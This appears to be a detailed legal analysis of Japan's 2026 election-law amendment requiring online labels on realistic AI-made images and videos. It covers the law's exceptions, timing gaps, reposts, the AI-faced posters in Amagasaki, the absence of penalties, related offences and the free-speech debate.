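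The rule is unclear for some AI-made videos of mascots. An animated mascot in a drawn landscape is exempt. If AI puts the mascot in a realistic shopping street, viewers may think they are watching a person in a costume, as they often are at Japanese festivals. The wording of the exception suggests that such a video might need a label, even though the ministry's example of animation suggests that it doesn't.

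### Whose eye decides

The article does not specify which viewer must be at no risk of making the mistake. A fact-checker may see at once that a video is fake, while a commuter glancing at it on a phone may believe it. In defamation cases, Japanese courts ask how an ordinary reader would understand a text, and they might use an ordinary viewer as the standard here. Even then, the words "no risk" would make it hard to exempt a picture that deceives a sizeable minority.

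The person who posts an image will be the first to apply the test. If they also made the image, they know it is fake and will find it hard to imagine how it looks to someone who doesn't. Anyone who wants to be safe will label anything that looks like a photograph, even when they think the joke or trick is obvious.

Whether a given picture needs a label may also change over time. Viewers may learn to recognise a familiar type of fake, while improvements in AI make new fakes harder to spot. Takuma Ohamazaki, an election consultant interviewed by Kansai TV, expects a continuing race between the technology and the wording of the election law. He suggested that AI might become so good that nobody would recognise its use. Such images would plainly need a label under the realism test, but other people would find it very hard to show that one was missing.

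The February video of the alliance's dancing leaders is a borderline case. It turned two speakers into dancers, which is not a minor alteration. Many viewers presumably realised that two party leaders would not dance through a formal broadcast, but the setting was real, politicians do perform stunts in campaigns, and some people may have seen only a few seconds of the video. The text does not settle the matter, but the exception is worded strictly, so such a video would more likely than not need a label.

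The dance video would need no label, however real it looked, if its maker wanted only to amuse people and not to affect anyone's election. It would then be neither campaign material nor anti-candidate material.

### Satire

The article has no exception for satire or parody, so whether satire needs a label depends on how it is made. A satirical cartoon needs no label because it is a cartoon. A photo-like image of the mayor riding a dinosaur into the city hall should also be exempt, since nobody could mistake it for a real photograph. The ministry's two examples concern a picture's style rather than its subject, but the summary presents them only as examples, and the statute's wording is broad enough to exempt an impossible scene.

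Deadpan satire gets less protection. Much of it works because the scene is only slightly more absurd than real life, as in a realistic video of a thrifty mayor switching off the lights during a council meeting. Some viewers might believe the video, so the maker would need to label it if it was meant to make the mayor lose votes. The label might weaken the joke, but anyone could still publish the video.

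Another difficulty is that the exception refers to the image or video and does not say whether the surrounding post counts. Followers of a comedy account may understand at once that a video is a joke, but if a stranger shares it with an angry comment, others may take it for news. A satirist who relies on an account's name to signal the joke is therefore taking some risk.

Noriyuki Hayashi warns that overly broad rules could discourage legitimate criticism and comment. He wants the authorities to apply them cautiously and to consider how seriously an act, such as impersonation or using falsehoods to obstruct voting, endangers a fair election. The labelling duty makes no such distinction, since it applies to both a mild joke and a vicious impersonation if they look real. But an exception for satire would let people who make smears claim afterwards that they were joking. The lack of an exception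 is also easier to defend because disclosing the use of AI is a modest burden compared with a ban.

### How a picture was made and whether it is true

AI-made images and videos need a label if they look like real photographs or footage, even when they show events accurately. For example, if 500 people attended a rally that nobody filmed, an accurate AI reconstruction of the crowd needs a label. A realistic AI double of a candidate reading out the candidate's own policies also needs one, even if the candidate consented.

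Truth is the subject of the users' responsibility not to spread falsehoods about candidates, which is in the new first paragraph of Article 142-7. It extends to distorted facts and applies whatever tool people use, so it covers sound and text as well as pictures. The two rules can apply together or separately:

| | True to the facts | False or distorted, and harmful to a fair election |
|---|---|---|
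| **AI-made video that looks filmed** | A reconstruction of a speech the candidate gave: label needed | A candidate taking a bribe that never happened: label needed, and the rule on falsehoods also applies |
| **Real footage edited without AI** | A fair extract from a speech: no label | An extract cut to reverse the speaker's meaning: no label, but the rule on falsehoods applies |

A label would not excuse the invented bribe, because Article 142-7 does not exempt labelled material. The misleading extract needs no label because it was made without AI, although it may do more damage than an obvious AI fake. Noriyuki Hayashi stresses that the reform does not have the government rule directly on what is true. A duty based on how material was made fits that approach, since whether someone used AI is a factual question unrelated to politics.

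In its draft guideline for large platforms, the ministry considers both how content was made and whether it is true. Users must label realistic AI images whether they are true or false. The draft recommends that platforms detect AI content that could harm a fair election, such as false information about a candidate, and warn users about it even if the person who posted it added no label, according to Akinai's *Draft Guideline on Election Misinformation for Large Social Media Companies* (2026). The ministry explained that it gave no specific examples of harmful information because a list might make everything else seem acceptable, or lead companies to delete too much.

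AI editing tools complicate the table's entry for misleading extracts. Noriyuki Hayashi mentions software that turns recordings of speeches into short videos. Suppose a candidate says, "Some people want me to close the hospital, and I will never do it," and the software keeps only the words "close the hospital". AI has altered the video, and the change in meaning is far from slight. But a camera recorded every frame, so viewers who think they are watching real footage are right. The text does not specify whether the clip needs a label because the shortened statement as a whole was never filmed, or needs none because viewers have not made the kind of mistake the realism test describes.

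## Who must label, where and when

Whoever distributes the image or video online must label it, whether they are a candidate, a party, a supporter or someone with no link to any campaign. Making an image or video doesn't by itself create this duty. If a design agency produces a realistic AI video and the candidate uploads it, the candidate must label it. The enacted text, which the internal affairs ministry has published, has no exception for people who don't know that an image came from AI, so a candidate can be in breach because an agency didn't disclose that it used AI.

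Small accounts and single posts are not exempt either. Foreign nationals may campaign online, so they have the same duty to label as citizens. People under 18 still may not campaign, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported, but an attack that promotes nobody is not campaigning. A 17-year-old who posts a realistic AI video attacking a candidate therefore seems to have the same duty as an adult.

"Distributes" probably does not cover the social network that carries the post, because the 2026 law gives large platform operators a separate duty in a separate statute. A very literal reading of the word might include the network.

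### Only online material

The duty applies only to material distributed through "the internet etc." The Act defines this as any telecommunication that makes material appear on the screen of the recipient's device, except transmissions meant for the public to receive directly (in practice, broadcasting). Yokohama's election commission noted in 2013 that the definition also includes office networks and infrared links between devices.

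A candidate's television broadcast that contains a realistic AI scene needs no label on air, but it does need one when the campaign uploads it to YouTube. Printed leaflets and posters need no label.

### The Amagasaki posters

The online limit leaves out election posters, such as those in a by-election in Amagasaki, where four of the 12 candidates had posters with faces that looked AI-made. Campaigning for the one vacant city assembly seat began on 8 November 2026, Kobe Shimbun reported, and the city voted a week later, on the same day as its mayoral election. The four posters, numbers 9 to 12 on the official boards, included a man with a tattooed arm and a handsome older man. Some carried only a simple message.

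Three days before the vote, the city's election commission told Kobe Shimbun that at least one candidate, Hiroyoshi Hara, was "completely different" from the picture on his poster. One of the commission's officials had met him.

Hikoharu Konishi, the former prefectural assembly member who called the faces illustrative, has stood in many local elections around Japan. He or his secretary had filed all four candidacies. Candidates may register through a representative, so officials had not necessarily seen the four candidates. The commission asked Konishi to have them come to city hall or send copies of their identity documents. He replied that he found the exchange unpleasant, and officials had few ways to make anyone cooperate, according to News On Japan's *AI-Generated Election Posters Spark Controversy in Japan*.

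Kansai TV reporters searched the city and phoned the candidates but could not interview any of them. On the last day of the campaign, they found a street speech for one of the four, Koichi Sato. Sato was absent, and Konishi, speaking for him, asked the audience whether they felt any distrust.

An official said the commission could not have the posters removed because of freedom of political activity and freedom of expression. "We cannot go so far as to say that a photograph is inappropriate," the official said, in News On Japan's translation.

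The Diet had tightened the rules on election posters the year before the agreement, after someone displayed obscene pictures on the official boards during the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo. Since May 2025, the rules have required a poster on an official board to show the candidate's name where voters can easily see it, but they do not require the candidate's face. A poster must not damage anyone's reputation, offend public morals or advertise a product, and advertising carries a fine of up to one million yen, according to Shinagawa ward's *On the Act Partially Amending the Public Offices Election Act* (2025).

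Amagasaki is stricter about its election bulletin, the printed sheet that goes to every household. In *Can You Run without Your Own Photo?* (2026), an article by the Taiwanese news site DQ, a lawyer explained that candidates must supply a photograph of themselves from the previous six months. This rule did not apply to the posters.

The affair also raised suspicions about money. Public funds can cover up to about 610,000 yen of each candidate's poster costs. The head of a poster company suggested to Kansai TV that someone could make a picture with AI for almost nothing, claim close to the maximum and keep the difference. Konishi answered that costs were a matter between candidates and their contractors, and that he had followed the law and had the commission's approval. All four candidates lost, but they won enough votes to recover their deposits of 300,000 yen each. DQ reported on 23 November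 that there was no evidence of improper claims.

The labelling duty would not have changed these posters even if it had been in force, because the new law does not require labels on paper. DQ doubted that a small "made with AI" note in the corner of a poster would restrain people who set out to exploit the system.

The present rule leaves voters who rely on the poster boards with less information than those who look at a candidate's website. The writer Satoru Ishido, whom DQ quoted, pointed out that posters remind people that an election is under way, and that many voters judge candidates partly by their faces. One argument for treating paper differently is that a poster must name the person responsible for it and stays on its board, while an online picture can reach far more people in an hour.

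### Which elections and which days

The duty applies only to elections whose official notice falls on or after 1 March 2027, regardless of when something is posted. If an ordinary city gives notice of a mayoral election on Sunday 28 February and votes on 7 March, the old law governs the whole election, so nobody has to label an AI video even on 6 March. If a neighbouring city gives notice a week later, the new law governs its election from the first day.

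Within an election, the answer depends on the kind of material:

| | Before the official notice | Campaign period | Polling day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Campaign material** | Illegal | Label needed | Earlier posts may stay up, with their labels; new posts are illegal |
| **Anti-candidate material** | No label needed | Label needed | Label needed |
| **General political comment** | No label needed | No label needed | No label needed |

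The article sets no dates for campaign material, presumably because campaigning outside the campaign period is already an offence. It does set dates for anti-candidate material, but they leave a large gap. On 24 March 2027, the day before the official notice for the governors' races, anyone can post an unlabelled, realistic AI video of a sitting governor taking a bribe, provided the post promotes nobody else, although defamation law still applies.

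The text does not make clear whether a video posted on 24 March and still online on 25 March then needs a label. The Act's provision on polling day can be read either way. Legislators thought they needed an exception to let people leave campaign pages up on polling day, which suggests that leaving something online can count as continuing to distribute it. But the exception, as shown in the internal affairs ministry's comparative table, refers to material "distributed" by the day before the vote and then left available, which treats distribution as already finished. Under the second reading, an attacker could post a video early and let it circulate without a label throughout the campaign, although anyone who shared it after the notice would be distributing it anew.

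The gap is wider in April because the elections are staggered. An ordinary city voting on 25 April has a one-week campaign, so its official notice should come on 18 April. On 10 April, the last day of campaigning for governor, an AI-made video attacking a candidate for governor needs a label, but the same kind of video attacking someone who plans to run for mayor of that city does not.

The separate responsibility not to spread falsehoods may not fill this gap, because it protects "candidates for public office", which may exclude people who have not yet registered. Legislators used a broader term in the same 2026 law's clause on disrupted speeches, which includes people who intend to stand and those already in office. A court could still interpret "candidates" more broadly.

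### Political content that backs no candidate

General comment does not need a label, even during a campaign. For example, a citizens' group that posts a realistic AI video of empty rice shelves and blames the government's farm policy does not have to label it if the group isn't trying to get anyone elected or defeated. If a candidate then shares the video with a request for votes, the candidate is using it as campaign material and must label it.

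Parties can take advantage of the distinction between campaign material and ordinary political activity. In a party-list election, a party's AI video is likely to count as campaign material. But in a mayoral race, where voters choose a person, an AI video about the party's positions that features no candidate could pass as ordinary political activity, though a court might decide otherwise because of its timing.

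Paid advertising raises a similar difficulty. During the campaign period, Article 142-6 lets parties buy online advertisements that link to their own campaign material. A realistic AI image on the linked page needs a label. The advertisement itself, which many people will see without opening the page, may be only a slogan and a picture, and the labelling article does not specify how to classify it.

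### What the label must say

The May agreement called for labels reading "AI-created", according to Jiji Press. The enacted article prescribes no exact words, but it requires the distributor to ensure that the recipient's screen correctly shows that the image or video "was created or altered" with AI.

The label "made with AI" should be enough for an AI-generated picture, and "altered with AI" for a photograph that AI changed. Konishi called the Amagasaki faces "illustrative", but that word would not be enough, because a stock photograph or a hired model can also be illustrative. "#AI" alone might not be enough, since it could mean that the post is about AI policy.

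The label has to refer to the specific image. If a post contains four pictures and AI made only the second, a note that "some images use AI" doesn't tell viewers which one, so it is hard to call that a correct display. A general notice on a candidate's profile has the same problem.

The article does not fix the label's size, position or duration. The words may go in the picture, under it or in the accompanying text, as long as they appear on the screen. An invisible watermark or a note in the file's metadata does not meet the requirement, because the viewer sees neither. It is less clear whether a label counts if it is in a caption that the app hides until the user taps "more", or if it appears for one second at the end of a two-minute video. Both are displayed in some sense, but a viewer could easily miss the label and take the footage for real.

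Using a platform setting that marks a post as AI-made should satisfy the article, provided the mark is visible to people who see the post. The text does not require distributors to type the label themselves.

Someone could also falsely label genuine footage of a rival's rally as "made with AI", much like the false claim about the Centrist Reform Alliance's crowd in February 2026. Article 142-5 does not address this, because the footage is not AI-made. The responsibility not to distort facts about candidates fits this case better.

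### Reposts and lost labels

Most viewers of a successful election video see it because someone shared it. Neither the internal affairs ministry's summary of the law nor its longer outline, which mostly restates the article, covers sharing. The ministry's draft guideline, open for public comment from 24 October to 24 November, is for large platforms rather than people who post, according to Akinai.

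The agreement's wording places the duty to label on the distributor, not the maker. A supporter who downloads an unlabelled AI video and uploads it again is distributing it, and so should add a label. The text makes no exception for videos that somebody else made or that the first person to post them should have labelled.

The repost button is a harder case because it sends the original post to the user's followers without letting the user edit it. If the original has a label, the label stays on the repost. If it has none, the user can add a comment such as "This video is AI-made" above the post, or not share it. Reposting is more naturally read as distribution, since followers see the video on their screens because the user pressed the button, though someone could argue that the user is only pointing to another person's distribution.

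That reading places a heavy burden on people who share in good faith. Someone who reposts a video of a candidate has no reliable way to tell whether AI made it. A rule that covered only people who knew, or should have known, that AI made the video would be fairer to them, but it would also give careless or malicious sharers an easy excuse. The article contains no such condition, though the lack of a penalty makes the burden less harsh than it sounds.

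Whether a repost needs a label also depends on its purpose. A fact-checker who shows a fake to expose it is not trying to get anyone elected or defeated, so the repost is not campaign or anti-candidate material. A rival's supporter who shares the fake to prove that the other side cheats may well be trying to defeat a candidate, and would then need to label it. The accusation "they faked this with AI" would probably count as a label.

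A label can also be lost when a video is copied. For example, a candidate might properly label a video by writing "made with AI" in the caption, and a fan might save it and upload it without the caption. The article ties the label to the transmission of the distributor's own material, so the candidate seems to have met the duty and the fan seems to have broken it. The text does not require the candidate to choose a label that survives copying. A label inside the picture is more likely to survive than a caption, but anyone can crop it out if it is near the edge.

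### Email and private messages

The definition of "the internet etc." is broad enough to cover private messages on LINE and, from March 2027, email. The article has no exception for communication that the public can't see.

It also doesn't specify how many recipients make a distribution. A message to a supporters' group of 300 people surely qualifies, but it's less clear whether one picture sent by a woman to her brother does. The old email rules suggest that it might, because they described sending campaign email as distributing material even though each message went to a particular person who had agreed to receive it. However, those rules were written with mailing lists in mind, and legislators probably didn't want to require labels on family conversations.

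Until the 2026 law's email reform takes effect, campaign email must be labelled as such, name the sender and tell recipients how to refuse further messages. An email attacking a candidate must show the sender's name and address. The reform abolishes these requirements and their penalties but leaves the ordinary duty to show contact details. From March, a person who receives a realistic AI smear by email should therefore learn that AI made it, but may no longer learn the sender's name.

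The reform gives voters more room to campaign. When the lower house committee approved the bills, the Communist lawmaker Tetsuya Shiokawa called for expanding voters' freedom, according to his party's newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*. In private messages, though, compliance with the labelling duty will depend almost entirely on the sender, since only the recipients can notice a missing label.

### A street scene in April 2027

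Suppose Sato, the mayor of an ordinary city, is running against Tanaka in the election of 25 April 2027. On 20 April, one of Tanaka's supporters asks an AI tool for a picture of the city's main shopping street with every shop closed and rubbish on the pavement. The result looks like a photograph. The supporter, who is 34 and has no role in the campaign, wants to post it on X with the words "Four more years of Sato. Vote for Tanaka."

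The new law applies to this election because the official notice came on 18 April, after 1 March. The picture could pass for a photograph of the street, and AI generated all of it, so the exception for minor alterations does not apply. It makes no difference that neither candidate appears in it.

The post needs a label because it asks for votes for Tanaka, which makes it campaign material, and 20 April is within the campaign period. Without its last sentence, the post would attack Sato without explicitly promoting anyone. It would still need a label, because anti-candidate material needs one from the official notice to polling day. On 17 April, the full post would have been illegal early campaigning, while the attack alone would have been lawful without an AI label, as long as its real aim was not to help Tanaka.

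X is online, so the duty applies. The supporter must add the label, and Tanaka has no duty unless Tanaka also distributes the picture. If the campaign's account reposts it, the campaign should check that the label is there. The supporter's username already meets the requirement to show contact details.

The supporter should also consider whether the post is truthful. If readers will understand the picture as a warning about the future, it is rhetoric. But if the words were "Our high street this morning" and the shops were open, the post would be false even with a label.

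On polling day, the supporter can leave a labelled post up but must not update it or post it again. If the supporter notices only then that a post has no label, adding one might count as updating campaign material. The text includes no way to correct the mistake, so deleting the post is safer.

The label should read "This image was made with AI", or "この画像はAIで作成したものです" in Japanese. If the supporter had started from a real photograph of the street and used AI to make the shops look closed, "altered with AI" would be more accurate. The words can go at the start of the post, where readers see them without tapping. Putting them on the picture itself, in letters large enough to read on a phone, also satisfies the article and makes the label more likely to remain when someone copies the image.

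## A legal duty without a penalty

Anyone who posts an unlabeled, realistic AI video to win votes for a candidate will break Article 142-5 but will not commit a crime. Most of the Public Offices Election Act's penalties for improper campaigning are in Articles 243 and 244, which list each punishable breach. The amending law does not add missing labels to either list. It also does not let an election commission order anyone to add a label or delete a post.

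The drafters are very unlikely to have overlooked penalties, because they edited both lists. They deleted three email offences but kept the penalty of up to two years in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen for breaking the next article, 142-6, on paid online advertising. Neither of the two reviews scheduled in the law concerns penalties for missing labels.

### The repealed email penalties

Until March 2027, anyone who sends campaign email to people who have not agreed to receive it, or who keeps sending it after they refuse, risks up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 500,000 yen. Anyone who sends campaign email without their name, a statement that it is campaign email, or instructions for refusing it risks up to one year in prison or a fine of up to 300,000 yen. The same maximum applies to email that attacks a candidate without giving the sender's name and address, according to the internal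 affairs ministry's comparative table.

Under the Act, omitting a name from an email has been a crime, while omitting contact details from a website has been a breach with no penalty. When the drafters brought email under the website rules, they chose to have no penalty for either, and they did the same for missing AI labels.

This is sensible for ordinary voters, who should not have to study the consent rules before forwarding a candidate's message. It is harder to defend for anonymous attacks. The parties were strict about email in 2013 partly because the public cannot see it, and that is still true. Fact-checkers are less likely to notice a realistic AI smear sent to 300 inboxes than one posted on X, and from March the email's sender will risk no penalty for omitting either a name or a label.

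The old offences will still apply to acts before 1 March, and to later acts in elections whose official notice came before that date. For example, in a city that gives notice on 28 February and votes on 7 March, someone who emails an attack on a candidate on 5 March without giving a name commits an offence.

### Removing a post that lacks a label

Under Article 4 of the platform law, a provider can immediately delete a defamatory election post that lacks contact details without owing the author damages. A missing AI label does not give the provider this protection.

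The new article numbers could easily cause confusion. At present Article 4 refers to Article 142-5, paragraph 1, the contact-details rule for anti-candidate material. From March, Article 142-5 will be the labelling duty. The amending law changes the reference to Article 142-4, so the protection remains tied to the contact-details rule. But the industry council's handbook, last revised in June 2025, has the old number. A moderator who reads it alongside the new Act might wrongly conclude that a missing AI label justifies immediate deletion.

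Even for missing contact details, the protection is narrow. The complaint must come from the candidate, a party or a representative, and the provider has to check who is complaining. A paper complaint needs a registered seal and a certificate no more than three months old, while an emailed one needs an electronic signature or an official identity document that matches the published list of candidates. The complaint must identify the post, explain how it damages the candidate's reputation, and state that it is campaign or anti-candidate material. The provider may then delete the post only after confirming for itself that the contact details are missing.

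Usernames on X and Facebook count as contact details, so this route will rarely be available there. Candidates will usually have to use the slower one, which gives the author two days to answer.

Suppose a defamatory AI video of Sato, the mayor seeking re-election, appears on X on Thursday 22 April 2027, and X contacts the author the same day. The author has until the end of Saturday to object, whether or not the video has an AI label. If the author doesn't object, X can delete the video on Sunday, polling day, without owing the author damages. If the author objects, this provision gives X no protection. If the video were posted on Friday instead, the waiting period would end after the vote.

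Platforms can still act under their terms of service, and the handbook's model letter to authors warns that they may. A company whose terms require AI labels can enforce that requirement as a matter of contract.

The handbook is also relevant to attack videos posted before the campaign and left online. The council holds that a page left unchanged since before the official notice has not been "distributed" during the campaign period. An update by the author or a new quotation by somebody else counts as distribution. The council was interpreting Article 4, but the labelling article uses the same word. If courts read both articles the same way, an unlabelled video from 24 March could lawfully stay online throughout the governors' races. A 2005 Tokyo High Court judgment, which the handbook cites in a footnote, could support the opposite view. The court held that a web page is distributed once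 its images are actually sent over the internet to a viewer, and this keeps happening for as long as the page is up.

### Three duties with different wording

Under the 2026 law, internet users have three duties, none of which carries a penalty of its own. Under the labelling duty, the distributor "must" make sure that the recipient's screen correctly shows that AI was used, so anyone who knows how a picture was made can see whether the distributor has complied.

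Under new Article 142-7, paragraph 1, people who use the internet in connection with an election must not harm its fairness by publishing falsehoods about a candidate or by distorting the facts. The verb is as strong as the one in the labelling duty, but the heading sounds milder because it calls the rule a responsibility. This may explain why two news reports described the law differently, though both fairly. The Star reported that the rules "forbid" users from spreading false information, while Jiji Press wrote that the law states their responsibility to prevent harm from it.

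Paragraph 2 is older and imposes a weaker duty. Users "must endeavour" to use the internet properly, so that they do not abuse freedom of expression and harm the election, for example by maliciously slandering candidates. Someone who makes an honest effort and fails has still met this duty. The text of paragraph 1 makes no exception for honest efforts or honest mistakes.

During the campaign, an opponent might post an unlabelled, realistic AI video of Sato asleep in a council meeting to make Sato lose votes. The video would breach Article 142-5 even if Sato really did fall asleep. If Sato was awake and the video harms the fairness of the election, it would also breach paragraph 1 of Article 142-7. If the opponent adds a stream of vicious abuse, paragraph 2 would apply as well. To punish the opponent, prosecutors would need an offence from elsewhere in the law.

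### Offences that already cover deceptive fakes

The most important of these is in Article 235 of the Public Offices Election Act, and paragraph 1 of the new responsibility article closely follows its wording. Article 235, paragraph 2, punishes anyone who publishes falsehoods about a candidate, or distorts the facts, to stop that candidate from being elected. The maximum penalty is four years in prison or a fine of one million yen.

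Prosecutors must prove that the accused made public a false or distorted statement about a candidate and wanted that candidate to lose. The general rules of the Penal Code also require intent, so the accused must at least have realised that the content might be false. A supporter who shares a convincing fake without realising it might be false does not commit the offence.

Article 235 is in some ways much broader than the labelling duty. It applies however the false material was made, so it covers sound recordings, printed leaflets and manually edited footage. It also protects people who intend to stand but have not yet registered. For example, the labelling duty does not cover an unlabelled AI video of a sitting governor taking a bribe if it is posted the day before the official notice. But if the governor plans to run again and the bribe is invented, posting the video to prevent re-election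 can still be a crime under Article 235.

Several other offences could apply to particular fakes:

| Offence | A fake it could cover | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehoods meant to defeat a candidate (Article 235, paragraph 2) | A candidate taking an invented bribe | Four years or 1 million yen |
| Falsehoods about a candidate's background, party or endorsements, meant to get the candidate elected (Article 235, paragraph 1) | A film star endorsing a candidate the star does not support | Two years or 300,000 yen |
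| Communicating under a false name or status to influence an election (Article 235-5) | A video message posing as one from a rival's office | Two years or 300,000 yen |
| Obstructing the freedom of elections by trickery (Article 225) | An official announcing that an open polling station has closed | Four years or 1 million yen |
| Defamation (Penal Code, Article 230) | A candidate hitting a child | Three years or 500,000 yen |
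| Insult (Penal Code, Article 231) | A degrading picture that makes no factual claim | One year or 300,000 yen |

Prosecutors can bring a case for defamation or insult only if the victim complains. A person accused of defaming a candidate escapes punishment by proving that the statement was true.

Much realistic AI material falls outside these offences, including most flattering fakes. An AI-made image of a crowd cheering for a candidate, for example, contains no claim about the candidate's background, party or endorsements. A picture of a ruined shopping street may mislead voters about the city without containing a false claim about the mayor. The labelling duty may be the only rule that applies to such material.

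A label would not necessarily protect someone accused under Article 235. A "Made with AI" label indicates that no camera recorded the bribe, but a viewer may still take the video as a re-enactment of a real event. If the caption presents the bribe as fact, that claim is false with or without the label.

No prominent prosecution seems to have tested Article 235 on an AI-made video so far. It is therefore unclear how judges would treat a clip that only hints at wrongdoing, or one with a tiny label.

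### The case for a penalty

The argument for punishing missing labels concerns people who post AI fakes to make voters believe in events that never happened. An honest label would weaken the deception, so they will add one only if the consequences of omitting it outweigh what they gain. Under the new law, they face almost no consequences. Labels will therefore appear on honest users' pictures but be missing from the deceptive ones, where voters need them most.

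In June, J-CAST News similarly doubted that a law with no penalties, which left the work to the companies, would be effective. Kazunori Kawamura, a Takushoku University professor who sits on an internal affairs ministry study group, told the outlet that the bill felt very much like a stopgap. He thought the parties had to do something because the local elections were close and the governors wanted action, but that working out the details would have taken time and drawn in the allegations about the prime minister.

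Omitting the label is riskier for some people than for others. The Communist lawmaker Taku Yamazoe told the upper house committee that parties and candidates who publish false information bear a heavy political responsibility for it, *Shimbun Akahata* reported. A candidate whose official account posts an unlabelled fake can expect bad press, but an anonymous account has no reputation to lose. The smear videos that *Shukan Bunshun* attributed to Takaichi's camp allegedly came from anonymous accounts.

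So the argument is right that voluntary labels will be missing from many of the worst fakes. But a penalty is justified only if it would change what deceivers do, and this is the argument's weakest point. Someone who invents a bribery story to defeat a candidate already risks four years in prison. If that does not deter them, a fine for the missing label probably won't either. The usual obstacle is identifying them, perhaps within a week and while they are abroad, and a new offence does not make that easier.

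There are two better reasons for a penalty. A labelling offence would sometimes be easier to prove than an Article 235 offence, because investigators would not have to establish what a candidate did in a private meeting. Files on a seized computer might be enough to show that AI made the video. A labelling offence would also apply to AI-made images of flattering crowds and ruined streets, which Article 235 mostly doesn't cover.

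Advocates of a penalty can also point out that, for more than a decade, the Act made it a crime to leave a name out of a campaign email, so Japanese legislators evidently did not object in principle to punishing a failure to disclose. But they have just repealed that crime. A penalty would most influence campaign staff, contractors and keen supporters, because the police can find them and they have something to lose. These people are also the most likely to obey a rule without a penalty, and the most easily frightened by the threat of prosecution.

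### Would a penalty silence ordinary voters?

The clearest objection in the Diet came from the Communist Party's Tetsuya Shiokawa, who asked the lower house committee whether even a "ban" without a penalty might make voters afraid to campaign, according to *Shimbun Akahata*. He argued that voters should have more freedom to take part in elections, and that tighter rules risk limiting them to a special few. He was talking about the responsibility not to spread falsehoods, and his party still voted for the bill. But his concern would apply more strongly to a rule backed by a fine or prison.

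This objection has some merit because the exceptions to the labelling duty are loosely worded, and reasonable people will disagree about whether they cover a smoothed face or a deadpan joke. Noriyuki Hayashi's warning that broad rules could discourage legitimate criticism applies well to these cases.

Kawamura raised a similar problem with policing falsehoods. He said the authorities must state their standard for judging something false. Without a clear standard, a company might treat one politician's video as fake and accept another's. Whether AI was used is a more factual question than whether something is false, so the labelling duty avoids part of this problem, but its exceptions bring some of it back.

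A vague penalty could still be constitutional. In a 1975 case about a street demonstration in Tokushima, the Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring marchers to "maintain traffic order". Its test was whether a person of ordinary understanding could tell if the rule covered a particular act. Judges who accepted that wording might well accept the labelling exceptions too. But voters would still have to decide quickly whether to post, without being able to ask a judge first.

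The best reply to Shiokawa's objection is that it is much stronger against punishing falsehoods than against punishing missing labels. Someone unsure whether an AI edit is slight enough to need no label can add "altered with AI" and post the picture anyway, but someone unsure whether a claim about a candidate is true has no such easy remedy and may decide to say nothing. Fear of a labelling penalty would mostly lead people to add unnecessary labels, although these would spoil some satirists' jokes.

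The remedy does not help people who share a video without knowing that AI made it. The Penal Code requires intent, so they would normally not be convicted unless legislators wrote the offence to cover carelessness too. But police could still interview them in the middle of a campaign.

### Police in the middle of a campaign

A campaign for mayor of an ordinary city lasts a week. If a missing label were a crime, a rival could report a volunteer to the police on Wednesday, tell reporters about it on Thursday, and benefit from the story until the vote on Sunday. The police might take the volunteer's phone and the campaign's list of supporters on it. If prosecutors decided a month later not to bring charges, the election would already be over.

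Japanese police already enforce many election rules, and candidates can report one another under Article 235, so a labelling offence would add to a role the police already have in politics. Police often give a warning for small breaches of the rules on posters and leaflets, and they could do the same for small labelling breaches. Kawamura wants them more involved, in a framework that links them with election commissions and companies. Advice through that framework might help a volunteer fix a missing label without a criminal case.

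The number of violations is a bigger worry. AI images are so easy to make that a single round of local elections could produce thousands without labels, and the police could investigate only a few. Supporters of the losing side would suspect a political motive in the choice of cases, even if there were none. When almost everybody commits an offence, officials have a lot of discretion over whom to pursue, which is particularly awkward when voters are choosing who will run the government.

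### Article 21 and the argument for more speech

Article 21 of the Constitution guarantees freedom of speech, the press and all other forms of expression, and prohibits censorship. Both sides of this debate can cite Supreme Court rulings that apply the article to elections.

In the *Hoppo Journal* case of 1986, the court upheld an order that had stopped a magazine from publishing an attack on a man who planned to run for governor of Hokkaido. It held that courts may not normally block criticism of candidates before publication, but that this attack fell under an exception for criticism that is clearly false or clearly not in the public interest and would also do grave, irreparable harm. A labelling penalty would interfere less with speech than such an order, because anyone could still publish the picture.

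The court has also accepted severe limits on how people campaign. In 1950 and again in 1981, it upheld the criminal ban on door-to-door canvassing. Given that record, it would probably uphold a modest fine for a missing AI label. The free speech argument is therefore mainly about whether legislators should impose such a fine, since the Constitution probably allows it.

Ichiro Aisawa, the LDP sponsor, cited free expression to explain why the bill's duties for large platforms carried no penalties. The same reasoning may also be why users faced none, but his explanation was about companies. Furuta, the fact-checker, sees some sense in the concern that strict state rules would chill speech, but adds that things will clearly get worse if nobody does anything.

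The Communist lawmakers proposed a different remedy. Yamazoe argued that false information threatens fair elections because the Act restricts campaigning too severely and leaves candidates few chances to answer false claims in person. He wanted to bring back official joint speech meetings, loosen the rules on debates between parties and candidates, and give voters more fact-checks. Shiokawa also proposed ending the ban on door-to-door canvassing and rethinking the limits on leaflets and the length of campaigns. Another LDP sponsor, Eikei Suzuki, replied that the parties would keep discussing these matters.

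The argument that the penalties are out of proportion has merit. A volunteer who knocks on doors to ask for votes risks a year in prison or a fine of 300,000 yen. From March, posting an unlabelled AI video of a rally that never happened will carry no penalty under Article 142-5, though it is hard to believe that door-to-door canvassing is the greater threat to a fair election.

More debate would probably help with rumours that circulate for weeks, but it would do less about a fake that appears on the last evening of a campaign, when nobody has time to organise a reply. Candidates may also struggle to be heard online. Furuta reports that YouTube videos about the 2026 election for governor of Okinawa drew about 183 million views between the official notice and the close of voting, of which the official accounts of the two main candidates received about 1.5 per cent. Sixty of the 100 most-watched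 videos were negative about one of those candidates, Denny Tamaki, and none was positive. These figures suggest that greater freedom for candidates would not by itself ensure that voters heard their replies, though they do not show how many of the videos were false or AI-made.

### A narrower offence

Legislators could also punish only the clearest cases. The Diet did something like this in its 2025 reform of election posters. The reform bans several kinds of undignified content from official poster boards, but its new fine applies only to commercial advertising, according to Shinagawa ward's summary. Officials can recognise advertising more easily than they can judge whether a poster lacks dignity.

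A similar offence for AI might cover anyone who knowingly posts a realistic, unlabelled video of a candidate saying or doing something they never said or did. It would exclude retouched portraits, mascots, stock scenery and people who share a fake by mistake, which would address most of the worries about vague wording and frightened voters. But many of the videos it covered would already be crimes under Article 235 if their makers wanted to defeat the candidate. The new offence would mainly add flattering fakes, and damaging ones whose falsity or purpose prosecutors could not prove.

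## What platforms must do

New Article 27-2 of the platform law requires large platform operators to take "necessary measures" to reduce the harm that certain information does to fair elections. Each company chooses measures that suit its service. The internal affairs minister issues guidelines, and the companies publish a yearly report on what they did.

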